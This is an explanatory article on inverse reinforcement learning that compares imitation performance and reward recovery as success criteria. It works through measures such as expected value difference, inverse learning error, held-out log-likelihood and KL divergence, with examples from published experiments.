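# Imitation performance and reward recovery as success criteria in inverse reinforcement learning

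## What inverse reinforcement learning sets out to learn

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from behaviour. Its methods take a record of what a person or program did and output a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a numerical score for how good it is. This reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the reward. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to train robots from human examples, to predict the routes of taxis and pedestrians, and to model what people and animals are trying to achieve.

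Researchers judge success in inverse reinforcement learning by two standards. The first is whether a program that optimises the inferred reward does as well as the person it learned from, and the second is whether that reward is the one the person was really pursuing. These standards are not equivalent, though it is easy to assume they are.

### States, actions and rewards

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving to explain why reward functions are hard to write down. A driver trades off a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, keeps away from the kerb, avoids changing lane too often, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently assign weights to these considerations.

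The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. The state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, such as the driver's lane and speed and the positions of nearby cars. The actions are what the driver can do, such as brake, accelerate or change lane. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, usually as probabilities, since other drivers are not fully predictable. The reward function assigns a number to each step.

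A driver who cared only about the present step would never overtake, so the model adds up rewards over time. The return is the sum of all the rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A driver behind a lorry might receive a reward of 0.5 for each step spent there. Pulling out gives 0 for one step, because of the effort and the risk, and the open road gives 1 per step after that. Over three steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying yields 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355 and overtaking yields 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so overtaking is better. With γ = 0.3, staying is better, yielding 0.695 against 0.39 for overtaking. An observer who sees the driver stay behind the lorry therefore cannot tell, from that alone, whether the driver likes the slow lane or gives little weight to the future.

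A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions recorded from a person or program called the demonstrator, or "the expert" in most papers. The true reward is the reward function that the demonstrator is assumed to pursue.

### The inverse problem

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the observer's problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given a Markov decision process with its reward function missing. In the classical version, the observer also knows the dynamics completely and sees every state and action without error. Solving the decision process with the recovered reward gives the induced policy, which is the behaviour that reward implies.

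Most of the difficulty is in defining "best explains". One natural reading is compatibility, which means that the reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) requires this of a solution, but the requirement is too weak by itself. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a return of zero, so all policies are optimal, including careful driving, parking on the hard shoulder and steering into the barrier. The zero reward is therefore compatible with every possible demonstrator and carries no information about any of them.

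Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem as a key issue and called it degeneracy. They characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Because that set is large, they added heuristics that favour rewards separating the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. These heuristics rule out the zero reward, but the choice among the remaining candidates still rests on a heuristic rather than evidence about the demonstrator. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit a 1998 paper by Russell with the general observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentifiable, so no number of demonstrations would establish which reward is the true one.

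Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between rewards never change the optimal policy. Doubling every reward is one example. Another is potential shaping, which assigns each state an arbitrary number, called its potential, then adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Other differences do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach. For example, two reward functions might lead to the same behavior in every situation recorded during a month of dry weather but to different behavior on ice.

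### A model of an imperfect demonstrator

Real drivers miss gaps, brake late and change lane for no good reason. If the observer insists that the demonstrator is optimal, a few such slips can rule out every reward function except trivial ones like the zero reward. Much of the field therefore works with a more forgiving model, maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart introduced. In this model the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading its choices over several actions. The result is a soft-optimal policy, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

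π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the reward for that action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the dynamics. V(s), the value of state s, is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over the available actions. It acts as a softened maximum and makes the probabilities add up to one. When the task has a fixed last step, a computer can work backwards from it. Q at the last step is the reward, which gives V for that step, then Q for the step before, and so on to the start.

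The choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between the Q values. If the driver has two actions available, a gap of 1 makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 73 per cent. A gap of 3 raises that to 95 per cent. Every action has a probability above zero, so a recorded slip can make a reward less probable but cannot rule it out. The model assumes that mistakes are random, and rarer the larger the loss in Q value, which fits a momentary lapse better than a settled bad habit.

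The model is then fitted by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. The usual starting point is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state or action such as speed or closeness to the car in front. In Gleave and Toyer's description, the algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes the soft-optimal policy for them. It then compares the discounted feature totals under that policy with those in the demonstrations, and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of. It repeats these steps with the new weights until they settle. The same procedure can be used for rewards that are not weighted sums, such as neural networks. The original justification from entropy does not cover these rewards, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still appears to work well in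 practice.

Under this model, the zero reward no longer explains every behaviour. If every reward is zero and the same actions are open in every state, all actions are equally likely, so a driver with three options would pick each a third of the time. When the recordings show a driver holding the lane nine times out of ten, a reward that favours holding the lane makes them much more probable than the zero reward does. However, in any one environment a family of rewards still leads to the same soft-optimal policy, and Cao and colleagues characterise that family in full.

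### Two aims from the beginning

Inverse reinforcement learning has had two purposes since its early papers, and Ng and Russell list both in their abstract. One is apprenticeship learning, which means acquiring skilled behaviour from observation, as when an engineer wants a helicopter to fly the way its pilot flies it. The other is ascertaining the reward function that a natural system is optimising. For example, a biologist may want to know what a foraging animal is maximising, and building an artificial animal that forages equally well would not answer that question.

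Ng and Russell also gave a reason to care about the reward for its own sake. In a passage quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), they say reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that a reward function defines a task better than a policy does, and they call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition. A reward for driving can be a few weights on speed, distance and lane, which is shorter than an instruction for every traffic situation. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change to the environment, such as noisier dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. For example, a policy of braking forty metres before the slip road fails in the wet, but the aim of slowing down in time without alarming the car behind still applies.

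This is a strong argument for having the right reward. It does not by itself justify a recovered reward that only fits the demonstrations, because such a reward may not be robust or transferable.

Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim about succinctness and transfer almost word for word as their motive for learning a reward, but they guaranteed only the performance of the learned policy. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is trying to maximise it, "without necessarily succeeding". They proved that, with enough demonstrations, their algorithm finds with high probability a policy whose return under the true reward is at most a small amount below the demonstrator's. They acknowledged that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". The guarantee depends only on matching the demonstrator's feature totals, and the reward functions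 that the algorithm tries are a means to that end.

Swamy and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers more commonly view inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as ways to imitate or forecast the demonstrator, while economists and cognitive scientists are often interested in the recovered reward itself. Swamy and colleagues aim for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's "no matter the true reward function". To find one, they compare the policy with the demonstrator under whichever reward, within a chosen class, makes the policy compare worst. If the policy does well even then, nobody needs to find out which reward in the class is the true one. Teaching reflects the same focus on imitation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) covers inverse reinforcement learning in its chapter on imitation learning, directly after behaviour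 cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without using a reward.

Swamy and colleagues give reasons for learning a reward that hold even if imitation is the only aim and the reward is not the true one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for some reward in a small class greatly narrows the search. The learner also practises in the environment during training, so it encounters the consequences of its own errors then, whereas a learner that only copies demonstrations may first encounter them later. They add that one reward, learned across several instances of a problem, can be used to imitate or forecast behaviour in new instances. Imitation then also begins to depend on the reward having captured something real.

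### The two criteria and their measures

Imitation performance is how closely the learned policy matches the demonstrator's behaviour or return in the environment where the demonstrations took place. A method succeeds by this criterion if its policy chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as the demonstrator, or earns nearly as much true reward.

Reward recovery is how close the recovered reward is to the true reward, ignoring differences that leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the environment's dynamics. This criterion therefore extends to situations in which nobody has watched the demonstrator act.

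Five measures are in common use.

| Measure | What it computes | Criterion | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the true reward | Return of the learned policy, in true reward | Imitation performance | The true reward |
| Expected value difference | Return of the best policy for the true reward minus return of the induced policy, both in true reward | Imitation performance | The true reward and its best policy |
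| Held-out log-likelihood | Average log-probability that the model gives to demonstrated actions outside the fitting data | Imitation performance | Further demonstrations |
| Reward distance | Gap between recovered and true reward, ignoring differences that never change the optimal policy | Reward recovery | The true reward |
| Return after transfer | True return of the policy induced by the recovered reward in a changed environment | Reward recovery, indirectly | The true reward and a second environment |

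Return after transfer measures behaviour, like the returns at the top of the table, but it belongs with reward recovery because the demonstrations contain no behaviour from the changed environment to copy. Any success the induced policy has there must therefore come through the recovered reward.

The choice among these measures can change what is being tested. Arora and Doshi ask how to measure the accuracy of an inferred reward. They reject subtracting one reward from the other, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the optimal policy. They also reject counting the states in which two policies differ, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, both measured under the true reward. Each step is reasonable, but the resulting measure evaluates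 behaviour, not the accuracy of the reward. A recovered reward can be wrong about every state off the demonstrator's usual path and still produce a policy with a value difference of zero.

Four of the five measures in the table require the true reward, which an experimenter has only in synthetic tests, where they wrote the reward function and generated the demonstrations from it. With recordings of real drivers, an experimenter can compute only the held-out log-likelihood.

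## Return under the true reward and expected value difference

In a synthetic test, the experimenter can score any policy π by running it many times from the environment's starting states and averaging its returns under the true reward. J(π) denotes this average.

J does not depend on how a policy was produced, so an experimenter can use it to compare a policy from inverse reinforcement learning with a cloned policy or a set of hand-written rules.

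### Normalised return

A return of 40 may be excellent in one task and dismal in another. Researchers usually rescale it so that a policy choosing actions at random scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1:

normalised return = ( J(π) − J(random) ) / ( J(demonstrator) − J(random) )

If the random policy earns 10 and the demonstrator 50, a policy that earns 40 scores 0.75. Papers on ordinary reinforcement learning use the same formula with a standard algorithm in place of the demonstrator. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), for example, sets the score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to 1.

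The choice of zero point affects how impressive a score looks. *IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models and measures progress from the model's starting policy, not from random output. A policy trained on the recovered reward fell short of the demonstrator by 0.06 to 0.26 in true reward, which means it achieved 96 to 99 per cent of the demonstrator's gain over the starting policy. If the zero point had been random text, even the untrained starting model would probably have scored well, so a high percentage would have meant much less.

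The formula is misleading when the reference policy does worse than random. Suppose the random policy earns −50, the reference −60 and the learned policy −55. The score is −5 / −10 = 0.5, although the learned policy beat the reference. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023), whose reference is another standard algorithm, inverts the fraction in such cases, which gives 2. This fix is incomplete because a policy that earns −40 beats both the random and reference policies but still scores 10 / −10 = −1. Reporting raw returns beside the ratio would expose the problem.

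### Expected value difference, step by step

Expected value difference, or EVD, measures the loss against the best possible policy. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used it to compare several methods that output rewards of different kinds. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the optimal deterministic policy for the recovered reward, which has one fixed action for each state.
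2. Compute that policy's return under the true reward.
3. Compute the return of the best policy for the true reward.
4. Subtract the induced policy's return from the best policy's return.

In symbols, with π* for the best policy under the true reward and π̂ for the induced policy,

EVD = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Zero is a perfect score, and the result cannot be negative, because no policy earns more true reward than π*.

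In the earlier example of the driver behind the lorry, the true reward for following the lorry was 0.5 per step. Over three steps with γ = 0.9, the true return was 1.71 for overtaking and 1.355 for staying. Suppose a method recovers everything correctly except the reward for following the lorry, which it estimates at 0.7. Staying then appears to be worth 0.7 × 2.71 = 1.897, so the induced policy stays. Its true return is 1.355, so the EVD is 1.71 − 1.355 = 0.355. If the estimate were 0.6, staying would appear to be worth 1.626, so the induced policy would overtake and the EVD would be zero.

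Levine and colleagues used deterministic policies because they thought it unfair to score some of the methods they tested on soft-optimal policies. Those methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats every alternative by a margin, and they contain no model of random choice.

### Inverse learning error

Arora and Doshi give the name inverse learning error, or ILE, to the measure they settle on, the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one. It combines the differences in all states into one number:

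ILE = ‖ V(demonstrator's policy) − V(learned policy) ‖

In the most common version, the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all states. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) trace the measure to Choi and Kim and point out that it grows with the number of states. If the learned policy loses 0.5 in every state, the ILE is 128 on a 16 by 16 grid and 512 on a 32 by 32 grid, though the policy is equally good on both. EVD averages over the starting states, so it is 0.5 on both grids. When every state is equally likely to be the start and the demonstrator is optimal, the ILE is the EVD multiplied by the number of states. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) makes the same point about its own loss, which is also a sum over all states.

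More importantly, EVD and ILE cover different states. If every journey begins at the same junction, EVD doesn't measure what the policy would do on roads it never reaches. ILE includes those roads, even ones the demonstrator never drove. This makes ILE the stricter test within a single environment, and Arora and Doshi also recommend it for checking generalisation. Both metrics score behaviour rather than the recovered reward itself.

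### Why EVD is a mixed measure

Researchers often use EVD to judge the recovered reward. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that a lower EVD means the estimated reward better captures the qualities of the true one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) list EVD among the measures that evaluate the recovered reward, and use a separate score for the policy that the method outputs. By contrast, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines EVD for any policy, including one that an engineer tuned by hand, so its definition does not require a recovered reward.

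Both readings have some basis, because the calculation uses the recovered reward only in its first step, to determine the induced policy. In the lorry example, if the recovered reward for following the lorry is below about 0.63, the induced policy overtakes and the EVD is zero. A reward of −100 therefore scores as well as the true reward of 0.5. Any reward above 0.63 gives the same loss of 0.355, however large the error.

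A low EVD shows that the induced policy earns about as much as the best one in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Imitating a good demonstrator is enough to achieve this. A method could assign a reward of 1 to whatever the demonstrator did in each state and 0 to everything else. Optimising that reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, so the EVD is zero if the demonstrator was optimal, even though the reward contains nothing about speed, distance or lorries.

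Suppose a second environment in which the open road lasts one step less, so that the driver has only two steps in all. Under the true reward, staying now earns 0.95 and overtaking 0.9, so staying is better. An induced policy stays only if the recovered reward for following the lorry is above about 0.47. To score zero on both roads, the method must therefore recover a value between about 0.47 and 0.63. This range includes the true value of 0.5 but excludes −100, which passed on the first road alone. A further road narrows the range only if different values within it lead to different choices on that road.

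Sanghvi and colleagues report a result that may show the gap within one environment. In a grid with paths, obstacles and a goal, two approximate methods did poorly with few demonstrations. Their reported poor scores include the likelihood of the demonstrator's path, the return of the output policy, and a direct distance between the recovered and true rewards, but not EVD. If the omission is deliberate, the recovered rewards were still visibly wrong when their optimal policies were already acceptable.

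*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by scoring the policy and the reward separately. It uses five measures. One is the loss in return in the target environment. Another is the squared error of the recovered reward in the source environment, weighted by how much each state and action counts there. The other three compare estimated values with the true ones.

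### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues designed their tests to contrast old and new environments. Objectworld, the better known of the two tests, is a grid with coloured objects in random cells. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, and each action has a 30 per cent chance of sending it in a different, random direction. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere.

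The other colours do not affect the reward. The learner receives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of every inner and outer colour, and must work out which distances matter and that they matter in combination. Being close to colour 1 is good or bad depending on the distance to colour 2, and a weighted sum of the distances cannot represent this.

On 32 by 32 grids, Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps, which they sampled from a soft-optimal policy. In a separate series they fixed the number of demonstrations at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. They repeated each test with eight random environments. Each time, they computed EVD on the training grid and on four transfer grids, which had the same size and number of colours but new object positions. (Levine and colleagues give ten transfer grids on their poster.)

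With 16 or more demonstrations, the paper's own method consistently recovered rewards that performed as well as the true reward, and adding distractors reduced performance only slightly. A maximum entropy method limited to weighted sums of features improved with more data but still performed worse. FIRL could build nonlinear rewards but assumed an optimal demonstrator, so it overfit the demonstrations, producing an overly complex reward under which the demonstrator's random slips would have been the best actions.

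The highway test is the clearest example of transfer scores showing a difference between methods that the training scores understated. The agent drives on a three-lane road among cars and motorcycles, some of them police. The true reward favours driving as fast as possible, but no more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, the new method was only modestly better than its rivals on the training roads but much better on the transfer roads. Levine and colleagues concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward but had not expressed it in terms of the correct features.

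Two design choices limit the conclusion. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and they expected the older methods to do comparably well where good features are already known. The transfer environments also came from the same generator as the training ones, with the same features and dynamics, so a reward that confuses two quantities that always occur together in such environments would still pass. The tests are therefore good evidence about which features a method has picked up, but weaker evidence about the rest of the reward. Transfer to different dynamics raises further problems.

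Levine and colleagues released their code and full results, and Objectworld is still in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) reports lower EVD than the 2011 method on both training and transfer grids. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rusu, Praturu and colleagues again used 32 by 32 grids and four transfer environments, with 16 repeats. They calculate the reward from the distance between a state's features and a learned point in curved space. With enough demonstrations, the most strongly curved version they tested had the lowest EVD on both training and transfer grids.

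### Ties, scale and the zero reward

Two policies can both be optimal for the true reward, like two equally quick routes home. The expected value difference (EVD) is zero for either. This is an advantage over counting mismatched actions, which would penalise a learner for taking a different route from the expert.

When two actions are equally good under the recovered reward, the induced policy depends on how the software breaks the tie, often by taking whichever action comes first in a list. Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, so its EVD can be anything from zero to the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. On a straight, empty road, a program whose first listed action is "keep lane" could give the zero reward an EVD of zero. Snoswell and colleagues say that their extension of EVD to several rewards is zero only if the matched rewards have the same optimal policies,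 but a lucky tie-break can make it zero even when those policies differ. Reporting the EVD of the worst tied policy would keep lucky tie-breaks from improving the result.

With soft-optimal policies, EVD does not depend on tie-breaking but does depend on the scale of the reward. For a single choice between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0, the table gives the EVD of four recovered rewards under three conventions.

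| Recovered reward | Deterministic policy, against the optimum | Soft-optimal policy, against the optimum | Soft-optimal policy, against a soft-optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both actions | 0 or 1, depending on the tie-break | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| One tenth of the true reward | 0 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exactly the true reward | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Three times the true reward | 0 | 0.05 | −0.22 |

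Under the deterministic convention, every positive multiple of the true reward has an expected value difference (EVD) of zero, which is reasonable if differences in scale should be ignored. Another convention compares the learned reward's soft-optimal policy with the optimum. The soft-optimal policy for the true reward takes the better action only 73 per cent of the time, so even exact recovery has an EVD of 0.27. Tripling the reward makes the policy take the better action more often, which lowers the EVD. An experimenter who uses the soft-optimal convention to choose between methods will favour those that overestimate the reward's scale.

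Rusu and colleagues computed EVD with both deterministic and soft-optimal policies, and their strongly curved model performed best with both. When the two agree, a ranking is less likely to be due to the choice of policy type. Sanghvi and colleagues use "Stochastic EVD" for the loss of the policy that a method outputs, which is the relevant figure for anyone who plans to deploy that policy.

### The demonstrator as the baseline

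The last column of the table replaces the optimum with a demonstrator who occasionally makes mistakes. This has the advantage that exact recovery scores zero, but it also makes negative scores possible. Levine and colleagues used this type of baseline for human drivers, comparing each learned policy with the stochastic policy under the true reward. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) subtracts from the value of "the true policy" in a test where the demonstrations follow a Boltzmann distribution, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. If that distribution is the true policy, a score of zero means that the learned policy performs as well as an imperfect demonstrator.

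A negative score means that the learner achieved a higher return than the demonstrator. An engineer who wants a capable machine would count this as a success, but a psychologist who wants to predict the demonstrator's mistakes would not. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes the absolute value of the difference, which is harmless when the reference is the optimum. When the reference is a demonstrator, this would turn −0.22 into 0.22 and make an improvement look like a shortfall.

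### Environments with little to lose

If all policies earn the same return under the true reward, EVD is zero for every recovered reward. This can happen by accident in Objectworld, where a grid without any object of outer colour 1 has a true reward of zero in every cell. A transfer test on such a grid can't distinguish between recovered rewards. Grids with few objects have nearly the same problem because most of their cells are neutral, so a low raw EVD on a sparse grid may reflect an easy test.

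Normalising EVD shows how large a loss is relative to the differences in return between policies in that environment. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides EVD by the gap between the optimal and random policies, so the optimal policy scores 0 and the random policy scores 1. Snoswell and colleagues divide by the gap between the best and worst policies, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. If the best policy earns 50, the random one 10 and the worst −30, a policy that earns 40 scores 0.25 by the first method and 0.125 by the second. If all policies earn the same, both formulas become zero divided by zero, and the environment cannot be used to compare policies by return. If they earn almost the same, the small denominator magnifies any noise in the estimated returns.

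### Without the true reward

Nobody can compute J outside synthetic tests, but there are ways to estimate how large the EVD might be. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* samples many rewards from a probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations, and computes the policy's EVD as if each were the true reward. Its bound is a level that, for example, 95 per cent of the results do not exceed. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency* uses a bound on the normalised EVD as a stopping rule, so that a robot can stop collecting demonstrations once the bound is low enough. The policy can pass even if several quite different rewards remain plausible, provided that it does well under nearly all of them. The bound's reliability depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator, because that model determines which rewards count as plausible.

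Rusu and colleagues used EVD for Objectworld but not for their study of people walking around a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. They fitted their models to 18 recorded paths and simulated walks from the starting points of four others. They scored the models by the average distance between the simulated and real visitors, which measures only imitation.

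## Likelihood of held-out demonstrations

When nobody knows the true reward, as with the visitors to the ceramics gallery, an experimenter can still check how well a model predicts recorded choices. The experimenter sets some demonstrations aside, fits the model to the rest, and looks up the probability that the model gives to each action in the demonstrations set aside. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the held-out log-likelihood:

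LL = (1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of held-out actions and π is the model's policy. The score is zero if the model gave every held-out action a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. Raising e to the power of the score gives the typical probability the model assigned to a held-out action. For example, a driver model that picks among three options at random scores −1.10, which gives a probability of one third. Many papers reverse the sign, so that lower is better.

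### Scoring real recordings

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the dynamics' probability for each next state. Sanghvi and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the dynamics terms do not depend on the reward, so they cancel when candidate rewards are compared. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) splits the likelihood the same way, but discounts later steps. The experimenter still needs the dynamics to compute the soft-optimal policy for each candidate reward, but does not need the true reward.

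Held-out likelihood can be used to evaluate models of animal behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) reports a test on ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. A model in which each mouse switches between several intentions scored −0.65, against −0.73 for an earlier model of the same type. The score levelled off from four intentions onwards, so the researchers chose three and interpreted them as seeking water, going home and exploring. The plateau is evidence that three intentions are enough for prediction, but the score can't be used to confirm the researchers' interpretation of them.

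The score's meaning depends on which data the experimenter holds out. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, studied 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo and tanker vessels in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide, and at each step a ship could stay in its cell or move to one of up to six neighbouring cells. No vessel in the test set appeared in the training set, so the score measured prediction for unfamiliar ships. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, held out street layouts and traffic scenarios but kept the same people in both sets, so their score measured prediction for familiar people in new situations.

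The result also depends on the averaging method. In the Arctic study, replacing a linear reward with a neural network raised the typical probability by 30 per cent when every decision had equal weight, and by 51 per cent when every vessel had equal weight. Much of the gain came from vessels that the linear model predicted very badly. The log-likelihood for the worst of these rose from −5.04 to −1.51.

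### Action agreement

A simpler measure is action agreement, the share of recorded actions that match the model's most probable action, but it ignores how much probability the model gave that action. Suppose a driver keeps to the lane nine times out of ten. A model that always gives "keep lane" a probability of 0.9 has an agreement of 90 per cent and an average log-likelihood of −0.33. A model that gives it 0.999 has the same agreement, but its average log-likelihood is −0.69, about the same as giving two options equal probability. If the model gives even one recorded action a probability of zero, the average is minus infinity.

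Kim and colleagues' results show how much the two measures can differ. In one of their tasks, 52 people crossed a simulated road, choosing among five actions at each step. The models included a hand-written rule based on the time until a car would arrive, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together until the policy's behaviour is hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

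| Model of the pedestrians | Action agreement | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no reward | 69% | −0.95 |
| Hand-written rule, no reward | 49% | −1.17 |
| Kim and colleagues' new method | 65% | −1.58 |
| Standard AIRL | 55% | −15.67 |

A uniform guess among five actions has a log-likelihood of −1.61. Standard AIRL scored −15.67, far worse than guessing, although it predicted more actions correctly than the hand-written rule. To score that low, it must have given the actions it missed a typical probability below one in a trillion. The new method, the best of the reward-learning models, predicted almost two thirds of the actions correctly but barely beat a uniform guess on log-likelihood. Someone who needs one best guess at each step might reasonably prefer standard AIRL to the rule, but AIRL's probabilities are unreliable.

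In synthetic tests, researchers can also compare the learner's preferred action with the demonstrator's in every state, including states that don't appear in any recording. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) report this comparison in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but, like Arora and Doshi, warn that it can mislead.

### Divergence between trajectory distributions

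The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much the model's distribution over whole trajectories differs from the demonstrator's:

KL = E[ Σₜ log( π_D(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here π_D is the demonstrator's policy, and E is the average over the demonstrator's trajectories. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The dynamics terms cancel again, leaving a sum of differences between the policies in the states the demonstrator visits.

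The expected log-likelihood of a held-out trajectory is −H − KL, where H is the entropy (randomness) of the demonstrator's behaviour and KL is the divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. A demonstrator who chooses between two actions with probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent has an entropy of 0.58 nats per choice, so even a perfect model averages −0.58 per choice. With real demonstrations the entropy is unknown, so the experimenter can tell which of two models has the lower divergence, and by how much, but not how far the better one is from perfect.

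### What a low divergence guarantees

A low KL guarantees a similar return under every reward function, including the unknown true one. Suppose that the return of any trajectory lies between 0 and G. Then

| J(π_D) − J(π) | ≤ G √(KL / 2)

Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of trajectories. Their average returns differ by at most Gδ, because the most extreme case moves probability δ from the best trajectories to the worst. Pinsker's inequality bounds δ by √(KL/2).

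For KL = 0.02, the square root is √0.01 = 0.1, so the two returns differ by at most a tenth of G. If no trajectory can earn more than 50 and the demonstrator averages 40, a learner with this divergence averages between 35 and 45.

The KL in this bound is for a whole trajectory, so it adds up over the steps. Over 100 steps, a total KL of 0.02 allows an average of only 0.0002 per action. Once KL reaches 2, the bound equals G and is uninformative. The second-best Arctic model is well past that point. It scored −0.93 per decision and the best model scored −0.82, so its divergence is at least 0.11 per decision, or more than 9 over a voyage of about 85 decisions. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short tasks or very close imitation.

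Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote a sharper bound that accounts for how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the return. When this effect is small, the possible loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the divergence instead of its square root.

The converse is false, because two policies can earn the same return and still have a large divergence. In the earlier example of two equally quick routes home, suppose that the demonstrator turns left 99 per cent of the time and the learner turns right 99 per cent of the time. Their returns are identical, but the KL divergence is 0.98 × log 99 = 4.5. An engineer could use this learner without losing any return, but a traffic forecaster who used it would predict the wrong road for nearly every car.

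Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a method can ensure a good return without achieving a low divergence. If the true reward belongs to the class of rewards it considers, matching the demonstrator's feature totals directly limits the loss in return, even when no policy it can produce comes close to the demonstrator's full distribution.

### A high score without the true reward

A cloned policy can score as well as any reward model. It is also possible to write a reward that reproduces the clone exactly. If p(a | s) is the clone's probability for each action, define the reward as

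r(s, a) = log p(a | s)

At the last step, Q equals this reward, log p(a | s), so exp Q is the clone's probability for each action. These probabilities add up to one, so V = log 1 = 0. The step before therefore has no future value to add, and its Q and V are the same. This repeats back to the first step, so the soft-optimal policy is p at every step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this in general and call such rewards myopic. V is zero whatever the dynamics are, so optimising this reward on a wet road reproduces the driver's dry-road habits.

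Clones often score better than reward models. In Kim and colleagues' second task, in which 47 people drove on a simulated highway, the clone scored −0.62 and the best reward-learning model −1.51. The Arctic results show the same pattern. The last column gives the share of held-out destinations that a new agent reached after training only on the recovered reward.

| Arctic model | Log-likelihood per decision | Destinations reached by a new agent |
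|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 18%, after a peak of 39% |
| Neural reward with a code for each vessel | −1.62 | 59% |
| Neural reward | −1.49 | 59% |
| Neural reward with a separate shaping term | −1.43 | 81% |
| Earlier version of the per-vessel method | −1.29 | 35%, varying widely between runs |
| Cloned policy | −1.26 | no reward to train on |
| Transformer policy | −0.93 | no reward to train on |
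| LSTM policy | −0.82 | no reward to train on |

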